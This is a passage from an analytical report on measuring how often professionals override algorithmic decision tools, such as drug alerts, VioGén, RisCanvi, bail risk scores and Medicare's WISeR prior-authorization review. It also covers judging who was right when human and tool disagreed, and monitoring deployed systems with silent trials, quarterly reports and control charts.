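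Six clinicians developed criteria for a justified dismissal and revised them until they agreed on more than 90 percent of 50 test cases. They considered the trend in the patient's kidney function, whether the chart supported the prescriber's stated reason, and whether the patient had already tried substitutes. The researchers then sampled 300 dismissed warnings, 200 from the 25 prescribers with the highest dismissal rates and 100 from the others. Agreement between reviewers was excellent, with a kappa of 0.93.

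Of the 289 usable dismissals, 29.4 percent were justified. The rate was 28.4 percent for the frequent dismissers and 31.6 percent for the others, so weighting the two groups differently would barely change the result. But the sample included only prescribers who had received more than 20 warnings. The other 544 prescribers, who received about half of all the warnings, may have had better or worse reasons for dismissing them.

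The reason prescribers most often selected from a list when dismissing a warning was "patient has tolerated this drug in the past." Reviewers found the dismissal justified in only 58 of 180 such cases, so logged reasons are a poor substitute for reviewing the chart. Still, past use seems to influence prescribers strongly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process these drugs. Clinicians dismissed 60 percent of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4 percent otherwise.

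In Seoul, Park and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cho's group. They judged 92.4 percent of doctors' responses appropriate, mainly because only 7.3 percent of the alerts were clinically relevant. Their reviewers agreed much less than Cho's, with a kappa of 0.28 for the doctors' responses, so the 92.4 percent figure is less certain. Still, the doctors in Seoul may have dismissed more alerts than the doctors in Cho's study, and with better reason. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) likewise warns against treating an override as a sign of inattention or unsafe care.

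### Alerts that use machine learning

Fixed rules often produce irrelevant alerts because they don't account for much of the patient's situation. Machine learning might reduce this problem, but recent studies don't yet show clearly whether doctors dismiss its alerts less often.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines MedGuard, a system that flags drugs with no matching diagnosis in the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis that would fit. In 2023, MedGuard flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions at a Taiwanese hospital. Doctors accepted a suggestion for 56.55 percent of the flagged prescriptions and rejected the suggestions for the other 43 percent or so.

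That is slightly below the lowest dismissal rate in Poly's review, but accepting one of MedGuard's suggestions may only mean adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which leaves the doctor's prescription unchanged. To count automated overrides, an analyst would have to separate these corrections from cases where the doctor changed the prescription.

Acceptance fell from 72 to 51 percent over the year. Doctors may have lost patience with the system, but a change in the mix of departments could also explain some of the decline. The number of doctors using the system grew from 17 to 44 as new departments joined, and acceptance ranged from zero in rheumatology to 97 percent in ophthalmology. Some of the researchers are affiliated with MedGuard's developer.

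Advice from a language model is harder to code as accepted or rejected because clinicians can follow part of it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a tool at 16 Kenyan clinics, in which experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The professional-override share is 23.2 percent if following part of the advice counts as following it, and 80.5 percent if it doesn't.

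The experts rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They judged that only 28.4 percent of the clinicians' decisions to follow or depart from it were justified. Clinicians were free to ignore the tool and had no special incentive to use it, so these results may not apply where an employer expects staff to comply.

An unchanged record does not always mean that a professional overruled the system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that clinicians in Kenya left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of 1,469 consultations with a similar tool. They may have rejected its advice, or the advice may not have called for any change.

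### Risk scores that officials can change

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again, and this estimate affects how much protection she receives. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes about the same figure to Spanish officials. The officials may have had a newer count or been repeating the old one.

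Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the 95 percent figure in two incompatible forms, once as the share of cases in which the score remained unaltered and once as the share of officers who chose not to alter it. If 95 percent of officers never changed a score and the other 5 percent changed one in ten, the police would have kept 99.5 percent of scores, assuming equal caseloads. The share of cases is the more likely meaning, because both of the other accounts describe the figure that way.

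Even then, an officer may disagree with a score she leaves unchanged. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that officers can raise a score. If they cannot lower one, an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it, and her disagreement appears in the statistics as acceptance.

Scores that are too low are the more serious concern. A judicial review covered 98 cases in which a man killed his partner or former partner after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These ratings don't show whether the officers agreed with the score or doubted it but deferred to it.

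Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, hurt someone in prison or fail to return from leave. About 100 staff members, called validators, check whether its risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a senior official says that RisCanvi's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more".

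He did not say how many cases the figure covers or over what period, and the validators see the program's result before they decide. The figure concerns the risk level, not the later parole decision. A prisoner with a low score may still stay in prison, so RisCanvi's override rate for parole is unknown. Many prisoners also have no current score to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

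### Comparing scores with alerts

Officials change about 5 percent of VioGén scores, while doctors dismiss 46 to 96 percent of drug alerts. This gap doesn't by itself show that officials are more deferential, because the percentages have different denominators. VioGén produces a score for every case it assesses, but a drug alert appears only when the doctor and the software disagree.

| System | Departures as a share of disagreements | Departures as a share of all cases |
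|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts in Seoul | 63.8% | 8.8% of orders |
| MedGuard | 43.5% | 1.0% of prescriptions |
| AI for eardrum images | 20.8% | 8.0% of readings |
| VioGén | Unknown | About 5% of scores |
| RisCanvi | Unknown | About 5% or less |

As a share of all cases, the doctors in Seoul overruled their software only slightly more often than Spanish police changed VioGén's scores. The doctors using MedGuard did so less often than the police. (If some orders in Seoul triggered several alerts, the true share there is a little below 8.8 percent.)

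To find out how often officers defer, we need to know how often their own view differs from the score. Let c be the share of all scores that officers change and d the share with which they privately disagree. If they change scores only when they disagree, then

conditional override rate = 1 − c/d

For c = 5 percent, the results are:

| Officers privately disagree with | They follow the score in |
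|---|---|
| 5% of scores | 0% of disagreements |
| 10% of scores | 50% of disagreements |
| 20% of scores | 75% of disagreements |
| 40% of scores | 87.5% of disagreements |

A 5 percent override rate could come from officers who rarely disagree with the score but always override it when they do, or from officers who often disagree but nearly always give way. A small study could help tell these apart by having officers write down their own risk level before seeing the score. If they disagreed with 20 percent of 400 scores, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Officers would then follow the score in roughly 69 to 79 percent of disagreements, assuming the 5 percent figure is accurate.

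Staff opinions are weaker evidence, but they can make agreement with the system a less likely explanation for a low rate of changes. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The digital-rights publication GISWatch reports that each answer received a score from 0 to 8. According to the research institute HIIG, 2 percent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

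Those percentages describe the system's output, not how often clerks changed it. HIIG adds that the rules made changes difficult. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Given that much dissatisfaction, an unchanged profile is not proof that the clerk agreed with it.

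### Systems that allow no departure

Arkansas once let nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016, the state replaced their discretion with an algorithm that set the hours from answers to a questionnaire. Under a rule like this, professionals never overrule the system, so the conditional override rate is always 100 percent and the override rate equals the disagreement rate.

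The disagreement rate is then the only rate left to measure, and an analyst can measure it only if the nurse still writes down her own recommendation. Old records are an imperfect substitute. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of help a week before the change and 32 hours after it. A nurse had set the 56 hours at an earlier assessment, and a fair comparison would need a nurse's recommendation from the same visit that led to the 32 hours.

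Assessors also could not override the result of Australia's aged-care assessment tool, introduced in November 2025. But they may be able to change the answers that produce it. An assessor who thinks a man needs more help than the result would provide might describe his difficulty with walking as severe instead of moderate. The record would not show that she had overruled the tool. An analyst could look for signs of this, such as answers that assessors edited after seeing a first result, or an unusual number of people just above the cut-off for more help.

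### Review time

Some reviewers are allowed to overrule the system but hardly have time to consider doing so. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through PxDx, the system in the lawsuit mentioned earlier. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis.

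Cigna disputed the report, saying that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. This does distinguish PxDx from prior authorization, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

Very different ways of working can produce the same average. Suppose a doctor signs off 990 claims in batches, at 0.2 seconds each, and reads the other ten for 100 seconds each. Her average is also 1.2 seconds, although she gave some thought to ten claims and almost none to the rest. An auditor should therefore ask for the time spent on each case, the size of each batch, and any time that nurses or other staff spent on the file beforehand.

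Even a very short review can involve real judgment. In the eardrum study, Yi and colleagues gave doctors up to a minute for each image, but the median time was 3 seconds, both with and without the AI. The doctors still declined to adopt the model's answer in a fifth of disagreements. A specialist may need only 3 seconds to judge a single image.

The best benchmark for review time is how long the same reviewers take on similar files when they can't see the system's output. If they usually need eight minutes but spend 30 seconds when the output is visible, they are probably relying on it. Comparing review times with decisions also helps. If reviewers overrule the system only in the few files they keep open for more than a minute, the lack of overrides in the other files is poor evidence that they agreed with it.

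Cigna's reviews may have been quick because a mismatch between two codes left little for a doctor to judge. If so, the denials depended almost entirely on the list of accepted codes, and an auditor would learn more by having doctors examine that list than by measuring how long Cigna's doctors took to sign each denial.

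## Who was right when they disagreed

An override rate does not show whether the doctor or the insurer was right. To find out, an analyst has to choose a standard for judging them and then find the evidence needed to apply it.

### Rules, panels and outcomes

An analyst can judge a disputed decision by the applicable rule, by what a panel of experts would have recommended, or by what happened to the patient later. These standards can conflict. Suppose an 84-year-old woman breaks her hip, her doctor requests a stay in a nursing facility, and the insurer pays for a therapist to visit her at home instead. The refusal breaks the coverage rule, which entitles her to the stay because she needs therapy every day. But two of the three panel members think home visits are enough, and she recovers at home without trouble.

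Each standard has a weakness. A rule can be vague or out of date. A panel sees only the file and may share the habits of its profession. Outcomes depend partly on luck. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012), a paper about bank credit ratings, gives the example of an expert who raises a borrower's rating less than a year before the borrower defaults. The expert may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a pattern over many such cases can show which.

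Agreement with past decisions is a poor substitute for any of these standards. As Pollack and colleagues note in their kidney study, past decisions show what people did, which may not be what they should have done. If an insurer trains a tool on its own denials, the tool will tend to repeat them whether or not they were justified.

When the doctor and the tool disagree about how much care a patient needs, both can be wrong. If the doctor asks for 28 days, the tool projects 17 and the patient turns out to need 21, the tool was closer, but ending care four days early may do more harm than continuing it a week too long.

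### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selective labels, which complicated the Dane County bail trial, are also a problem when outcomes are the standard for who was right, though outcomes may seem the most objective choice. If an insurer refuses nursing care, nobody sees how the patient would have fared with it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions that people hope to improve.

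In an invented example, an insurer refuses nursing-facility care to 100 patients, and 30 of them return to the hospital within a month. If they had received the care, anywhere from none to all 100 might have returned. The refusals may therefore have caused as many as 30 returns or prevented as many as 70.

If the analyst assumes that nursing care never causes a return to the hospital, the refusals caused between zero and 30 returns. That assumption may be false, since patients can catch infections in a facility. A larger sample would not narrow the range. With 10,000 refusals and the same rate of return, the refusals could still have caused anywhere from none to all of the returns.

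The same problem arises when professionals override the tool. Suppose the reviewer approved care for another 20 patients whom the tool would have refused, and four of them returned to the hospital. Under the same assumption, between four and 20 would have returned without the care, so the reviewer prevented between zero and 16 returns.

### Ways to narrow the range

If an insurer assigns requests to reviewers at random, an analyst can compare the patients of strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose a lenient team and a strict team each receive 10,000 requests. The lenient team refuses 1,000 and the strict team 2,000. Later, 1,200 of the lenient team's patients and 1,350 of the strict team's return to the hospital. The 1,000 extra refusals led to 150 extra returns, or 15 for every 100 refusals, with a margin of error of about 9. With only 1,000 requests per team, the margin would be about 29,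 too wide to be useful.

This comparison depends on three assumptions:

- The assignment is really random. It would not be if the insurer sent difficult cases to its strictest reviewers.
- The teams affect patients only through their decisions. If the strict team is also slower, some of the harm may come from waiting.
- The strict team refuses everyone the lenient team would have refused, plus some others. Otherwise, the 1,000 extra refusals are a net figure, and the 150 returns may partly reflect differences in which patients each team chose.

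An insurer could also have reviewers mark the refusals they were least sure about, then have a computer approve half of those at random. No patient would lose care they would otherwise have received, so this trial would be easier to defend than one that refused care at random. Suppose the computer approves 400 of 800 such requests. If 12 percent of the approved patients return to the hospital, compared with 20 percent of the refused patients, the care prevented about 8 returns per 100 patients, with a margin of error of about 5.

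The result would apply only to borderline requests, and it would be reliable only if reviewers continued to mark requests honestly. A reviewer who knows that half of her borderline refusals will become approvals may stop marking refusals as borderline when she feels strongly about them. If some approved patients cannot find a bed, the trial will also understate the benefit of the care itself.

Reversed denials are an easier source of evidence to get, because the insurer first refused these patients and then paid for their care. Suppose 12 percent of them return to the hospital, compared with 30 percent of the patients whose denials stood. The care may explain only part of that gap, because patients who win appeals may have relatives who fight for them and also look after them well. Or these patients may have been sicker to begin with, in which case the care did more good than the gap suggests.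 The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike after the analyst adjusts for differences such as age and diagnosis.

A reversed denial can still provide direct evidence about the rule, because the facility's records show whether the patient needed skilled care every day, which the reviewer could only predict.

### New York judges and machine predictions

Researchers have made the most progress in determining who was right about bail decisions, partly because the law lets these decisions be judged by what defendants do. In the two places researchers have studied most closely, judges may consider only how a defendant is likely to behave if released. Outcomes are also missing only for jailed defendants, who can't miss a court date. Researchers therefore know the effect of jailing someone whom a judge released, but not of releasing someone whom a judge jailed.

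In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants would miss a court date, the only risk that New York judges are supposed to consider. The judges had a recommendation from a six-item checklist but never saw the model's predictions, so the study measures disagreement between the judges and the model, not overrides.

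Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed a court date. This doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they may have known about it and still thought jail too harsh.

To test that explanation, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases because assignment depended mostly on who was working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did, all its extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only a third did. Those extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent, while jailing the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent.

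That comparison is fairly reliable because it involves only extra detentions. Replacing all the judges' decisions with the model's ranking would also mean releasing people the judges had jailed. To estimate how those people would have behaved, the researchers used the outcomes of similar defendants judges had released. They estimated that using the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by about 42 percent without increasing missed dates.

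But the jailed defendants may have been riskier than they looked on paper. A judge might notice a gang tattoo that the data don't include. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The estimated gains shrank to about 14 percent fewer missed court dates or 19 percent fewer people in jail.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges. It did better than the judges, which suggests that they mostly added noise when they departed from their usual practice.

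The main objection, which the researchers call omitted payoff bias, is that judges may care about more than missed court dates. They found that ranking defendants by the risk of missing court would also have reduced arrests for new violent crimes by 15 percent and left the share of minority defendants in jail almost unchanged. But these checks don't cover everything a judge might consider, such as whether a defendant has children at home. A judge who releases a parent for that reason may be departing from the law without misjudging the risk.

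### Judges who depart from a risk score

In the second study, the judges did see an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The algorithm recommended detaining the 16 percent of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest. Judges departed from 54 percent of its recommendations to detain and 12 percent of its recommendations to release, or 18 percent overall. All of these departures are professional overrides.

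A judge can depart from a recommendation because she ranks defendants differently or because she wants to release more or fewer of them. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

difference = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again, and both rates count only released defendants. A judge who releases 80 percent of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge chose whom to release less well than the algorithm would have.

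The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate its misconduct rate. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share she released. They fitted a straight line and extended it to an imaginary judge who released all of these defendants. Her misconduct rate is the algorithm's rate at that cut-off. This method assumes that the line continues in the same direction. Unlike the earlier comparison of strict and lenient teams, it doesn't require strict judges to jail everyone whom lenient judges would jail.

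Because cases were randomly assigned, the researchers could estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without random assignment, they could have said only that the share was between 0 and 98 percent. On average, judges' departures from the algorithm's recommendations raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate.

They also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This estimate is less certain, since its standard error of 14 points gives a plausible range of roughly 41 to 97 percent. It also depends on the estimate that 14.7 percent of defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent, which would mean that judges tended to jail the safer defendants. That odd result would disappear if the true figure for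 everyone were 16 percent, which is within the margin of error.

About 10 percent of judges (six of 62) did better than the algorithm. The standard error is about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. But judges' performance was fairly consistent over time. The correlation between their results in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64, after adjusting for statistical noise.

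The better judges departed from the algorithm about as often as the others, so an override rate would not have identified them. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. However, the better group includes any judge with less than a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did do worse.

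Angelova and colleagues also considered whether the judges who seemed to perform poorly were pursuing other goals. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The better judges tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain the others' results.

Judges may still respond to pressures that have little to do with risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

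The judges in the 2023 study usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A treating doctor has examined the patient, may have known her for years, and has to consider her pain, independence and wishes, which a hospital readmission rate would not capture. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that nine out of ten doctors should defer to an insurer's tool.

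### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have useful information that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this called ExpertTest. It works as follows:

1. Pair cases that look the same, or nearly the same, to the algorithm.
2. Measure how often the experts' actual predictions were wrong.
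3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two predictions, then measure the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and count how often the swapped predictions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the experts have no useful information beyond what the algorithm uses, it shouldn't matter which patient in a pair received which prediction. If swapping the two predictions nearly always makes them worse, the experts must have had some reason for treating the patients differently.

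The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, whom doctors had to either admit or discharge. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be admitted within 30 days. For comparison, they used the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse.

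| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients in need who are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were correct less often than either version of the score. But they missed very few patients in need, which matters more in an emergency department than avoiding unnecessary admissions.

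For the test, the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if they admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. There were 44 such pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. If they had known nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have been right in about 22. The p-value was below 0.001.

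The result is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information missing from the score. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores. No algorithm that uses only those nine facts could fully replace this information, but one with more data might. The test doesn't show that the doctors were right in most of their disagreements with the score, or that letting them overrule it would improve decisions overall.

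Admission itself may also have affected the result. An admitted patient can receive urgent treatment and so count as having needed admission, while a discharged patient with the same bleeding might recover at home and count as not having needed it. Alur and colleagues think the problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the records show whether discharged patients came back. They acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that change the outcome.

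Failing to find that experts have extra information would not prove that they have none. With only 100 pairs from the same hospitals, just six pairs could affect the result, so the p-value was 0.061.

The test would not work on doctors' requests to an insurer if the doctors only ever recommend approval, because swapping identical recommendations changes nothing. An auditor could instead apply it to the number of days doctors request or to the decisions of sign-off reviewers. A blind panel's judgment would then be a better measure of accuracy than later outcomes, because refusing care can change what happens to the patient.

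### A ceiling on justified overrides

Banks also have to decide how many overrides are too many. A statistical model proposes a credit rating for each borrower, and an expert accepts or changes it. Tasche reasons that experts should change only wrong ratings, so the share they change should not exceed the share that are wrong. If it does, the experts are changing some correct ratings or the model is worse than the bank believed. Changing fewer is not necessarily a problem, since nobody can identify every wrong rating.

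Nobody knows the correct rating for each borrower either, so Tasche uses an approximation. He divides the model's grades into "safe" and "risky" and checks them against who defaulted within a year. A grade is risky if it is more common among borrowers who default than among those who don't. The approximate share of wrong ratings is

p × (share of defaulters rated safe) + (1 − p) × (share of non-defaulters rated risky)

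where p is the share of borrowers who default. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers default. The model rated 10 of them safe, and it rated 190 of the other 950 risky. It misclassified 200 borrowers, so the ceiling is 20 percent.

The ceiling falls as the model improves. Tasche measures a model's quality by its accuracy ratio, which is 0 if the model ranks borrowers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every defaulter below every non-defaulter. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves with the same spread, the ceiling is 50 percent for an accuracy ratio of 0, about 32 percent for 0.5 and about 18 percent for 0.8.

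These figures are probably too generous. In the example, 190 of the 200 errors are borrowers whom the model rated risky and who didn't default. But only 4 to 5 percent of borrowers in the rating agencies' riskier category default each year, so most of the 190 may have had the right rating. Tasche accepts that experts couldn't identify most of these cases with reasonable certainty. On the other hand, the approximation ignores wrong ratings within the safe or risky group, so it isn't a strict upper limit on errors across all grades.

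When there are only two possible answers, the basic reasoning also works for a system that overrules an expert. Overruling a doctor can be right only if her recommendation was wrong. If an insurer overrules 12 percent of doctors' requests, and an audit finds that 8 percent of all requests don't meet the coverage rule, the insurer must have wrongly refused at least 4 percent of all requests, or at least a third of those it overruled.

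An override rate below the ceiling is much less informative. In the earlier invented audit of 100,000 requests, the experts' findings imply that doctors were wrong in 15,200 cases, including 9,600 justified overrides and 4,250 requests that both the tool and the insurer wrongly approved. The ceiling is therefore 15.2 percent, above the override rate of 12 percent. But in 2,400 of the 12,000 overrides, the insurer overruled a doctor who was right.

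Tasche's way of estimating the ceiling is harder to apply to health insurance. A bank can normally see whether an existing borrower defaults, whatever rating the model proposed, but an insurer's refusal changes the patient's treatment and perhaps the outcome. Doctors' requests also lack grades that an analyst could divide into safe and risky. To estimate how often the doctors were wrong, the analyst would need an audit that re-reviews requests, including approved ones.

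## Using the measurements to evaluate a deployed system

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor drew the sample, but the software, the staff and the mix of patients change afterwards. A regulator or an insurer's compliance office therefore has to keep measuring, ideally starting before the system affects anyone.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system assesses real requests, but nobody who handles those requests can see its output. Doctors and reviewers work as usual, and the overseer later compares their decisions with the system's output.

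In an invented example, an insurer runs a new tool silently on 2,000 requests over four weeks. The tool would refuse 160 of them, or 8 percent. The insurer's reviewers refuse 60 of those 160 and approve the other 100. A panel reads the 100 approved files and finds that 70 met the coverage rule. If reviewers deferred to the tool completely after the launch, the insurer would wrongly refuse about 70 more requests every four weeks. The overseer can use this estimate to decide before the launch whether the risk to patients is acceptable.

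The trial can't produce an override rate, because the tool's output doesn't influence any decision. But it offers evidence that selective labels make hard to get later. The 100 patients whom only the tool would have refused still receive their care, so their records can show whether they needed it.

WISeR started six months after CMS announced it. The weeks when Innovaccer approved every Ohio request automatically could have served as a silent trial if it had run its unfinished software in the background, but EFF's account of the records does not mention such a trial.

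### A quarterly report

After launch, the overseer should report several rates together, because each can be misleading on its own. Suppose an insurer handles 500 requests a week, or 6,500 a quarter, and every refusal is an override.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 8% (520) | 5% (325) |
| Override rate | 4% (260) | 4% (260) |
| Conditional override rate | 50% | 80% |
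| Refusals appealed | 20% (52) | 10% (26) |
| Appealed refusals overturned | 50% (26) | 50% (13) |
| Overrides found wrong on re-review | 20% | 30% |

Wrongful overrides have risen from about 52 to 78, even though the override rate hasn't changed and successful appeals have halved. A manager who saw only the last two figures might think the system had improved. The conditional rate suggests that reviewers now defer to the tool more often. If the panel reads 200 override files each quarter, the 10-point rise in the error rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the rise is probably real.

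The report should also give results for each contractor and for important groups of patients. Suppose people with dementia account for 130 of the 6,500 requests, and their override rate rises from 4 to 20 percent. The overall rate would rise only to 4.3 percent. But this group would have only about five overrides in a normal quarter, and the 95 percent interval for five out of 130 runs from 1.7 to 8.7 percent. For groups this small, it is better to combine several quarters or have experts read every override.

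CMS's request for applications to WISeR lists figures that the companies may have to report, including approvals, refusals, decision times and reversals after resubmission. The list does not include the software's output for each request, which CMS would need to calculate a conditional override rate. CMS also plans to watch for later effects, such as more emergency visits or new prescriptions for pain medication after refused injections, and those figures would be useful in any quarterly report.

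### A weekly control chart

A control chart shows whether a change in the override rate is larger than ordinary weekly variation. If the usual rate is p and the insurer handles n requests a week, the upper limit is three standard deviations above p:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a usual rate of 4 percent and 500 requests a week, the upper limit is 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/500), or about 6.6 percent. The insurer expects 20 overrides a week and investigates if there are 34 or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone would produce that many about once in nine years. A week below the lower limit of about 1.4 percent also needs an explanation, since the software may have failed and approved everything.

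The usual rate must come from a period after the launch, perhaps the first 25 weeks, because a silent trial has no overrides. The limits also assume that cases are independent. If each reviewer handles 20 of the 500 requests and the correlation between cases with the same reviewer is 0.05, the correction from the earlier sections raises the upper limit to about 7.7 percent.

A weekly chart is slow to detect small changes. If the true rate rose from 4 to 5 percent, the weekly rate would take about 22 weeks on average to cross the 6.6 percent limit, and the insurer would have issued about 110 extra overrides by then. A second chart of quarterly totals has an upper limit of about 4.7 percent and would detect the same change in the first full quarter after the rise about 84 percent of the time.

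### Investigating a breach

The overseer should first split the override rate into how often the tool disagrees with doctors and how often reviewers follow the tool when it does. Suppose the tool normally disagrees on 8 percent of requests and reviewers follow it in half of those cases, which gives an override rate of 4 percent. One week, the override rate reaches 7 percent. If the disagreement rate has risen to 14 percent and reviewers still follow the tool in half of those cases, the likely cause is a new model version or a different mix of requests. If the disagreement rate is still 8 percent and reviewers now follow the tool in 87.5 percent of those cases, the overseer should look at staffing and instructions.

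To tell whether the new model or a change in the requests caused the rise in refusals, the insurer can run the old version on the same week's cases. If the old version would refuse 8 percent, the update caused the rise. If it would also refuse 14 percent, the requests have changed.

A policy unrelated to the tool can change the mix of requests. CMS is considering exempting doctors and suppliers from WISeR review if at least 90 percent of their requests are approved. Suppose such an exemption removes 300 of the 500 weekly requests but only one of the 20 overrides. The remaining 200 requests include 19 overrides, a rate of 9.5 percent. That is above the 8.2 percent limit for a week with 200 requests, although no patient has received a different answer.

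A policy change, such as a new coverage rule that requires an extra test, can also affect the tool and the reviewers at once. To see whether staffing explains the rise, the overseer should check workloads, new hires, and whether the rise is concentrated among a few reviewers. Clearing a backlog can cause a breach if the chart counts decisions by the week the insurer issued them. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that Genzeon, the company that reviews New Jersey's requests, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on February 6. If a company refused 40 old requests in one week, the chart would show a jump that week, even though the backlog began weeks earlier.

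### Stable rates that hide errors

A chart that stays within its limits shows only that the system is behaving as it did during the baseline period. If a quarter of the 20 weekly overrides were wrong from the start, the insurer would wrongly refuse about 260 requests a year without triggering an alarm.

James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness anyway. Doctors suspect AI in such cases, while the head of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, said he hadn't heard of any invented content. A person could also have misread the file. But if software routinely misread "no numbness" as "numbness", it would probably make that error at about the same rate every week.

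An update could also leave the override rate at 4 percent while changing which patients are refused care. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) discusses how equally accurate models can give different answers to the same case. Running the old and new versions on the same requests would show how many answers changed. But the two versions could agree on every request and both be wrong, so the quarterly re-review is still necessary.

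### Why there is no target rate

A system that often overrides experts' recommendations may be preventing waste or refusing needed care. If it never overrides them, its decisions are the same as the experts' recommendations, though it may save time by approving requests quickly.

Medicare certainly has wasteful spending to stop. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare spending on skin substitutes, which cover chronic wounds, had risen nearly 700 percent in two years. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports KFF figures showing that skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024. Average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. If a company bills for a product the patient doesn't need, refusing its request still counts as an override, even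 though the request isn't a sincere expert recommendation.

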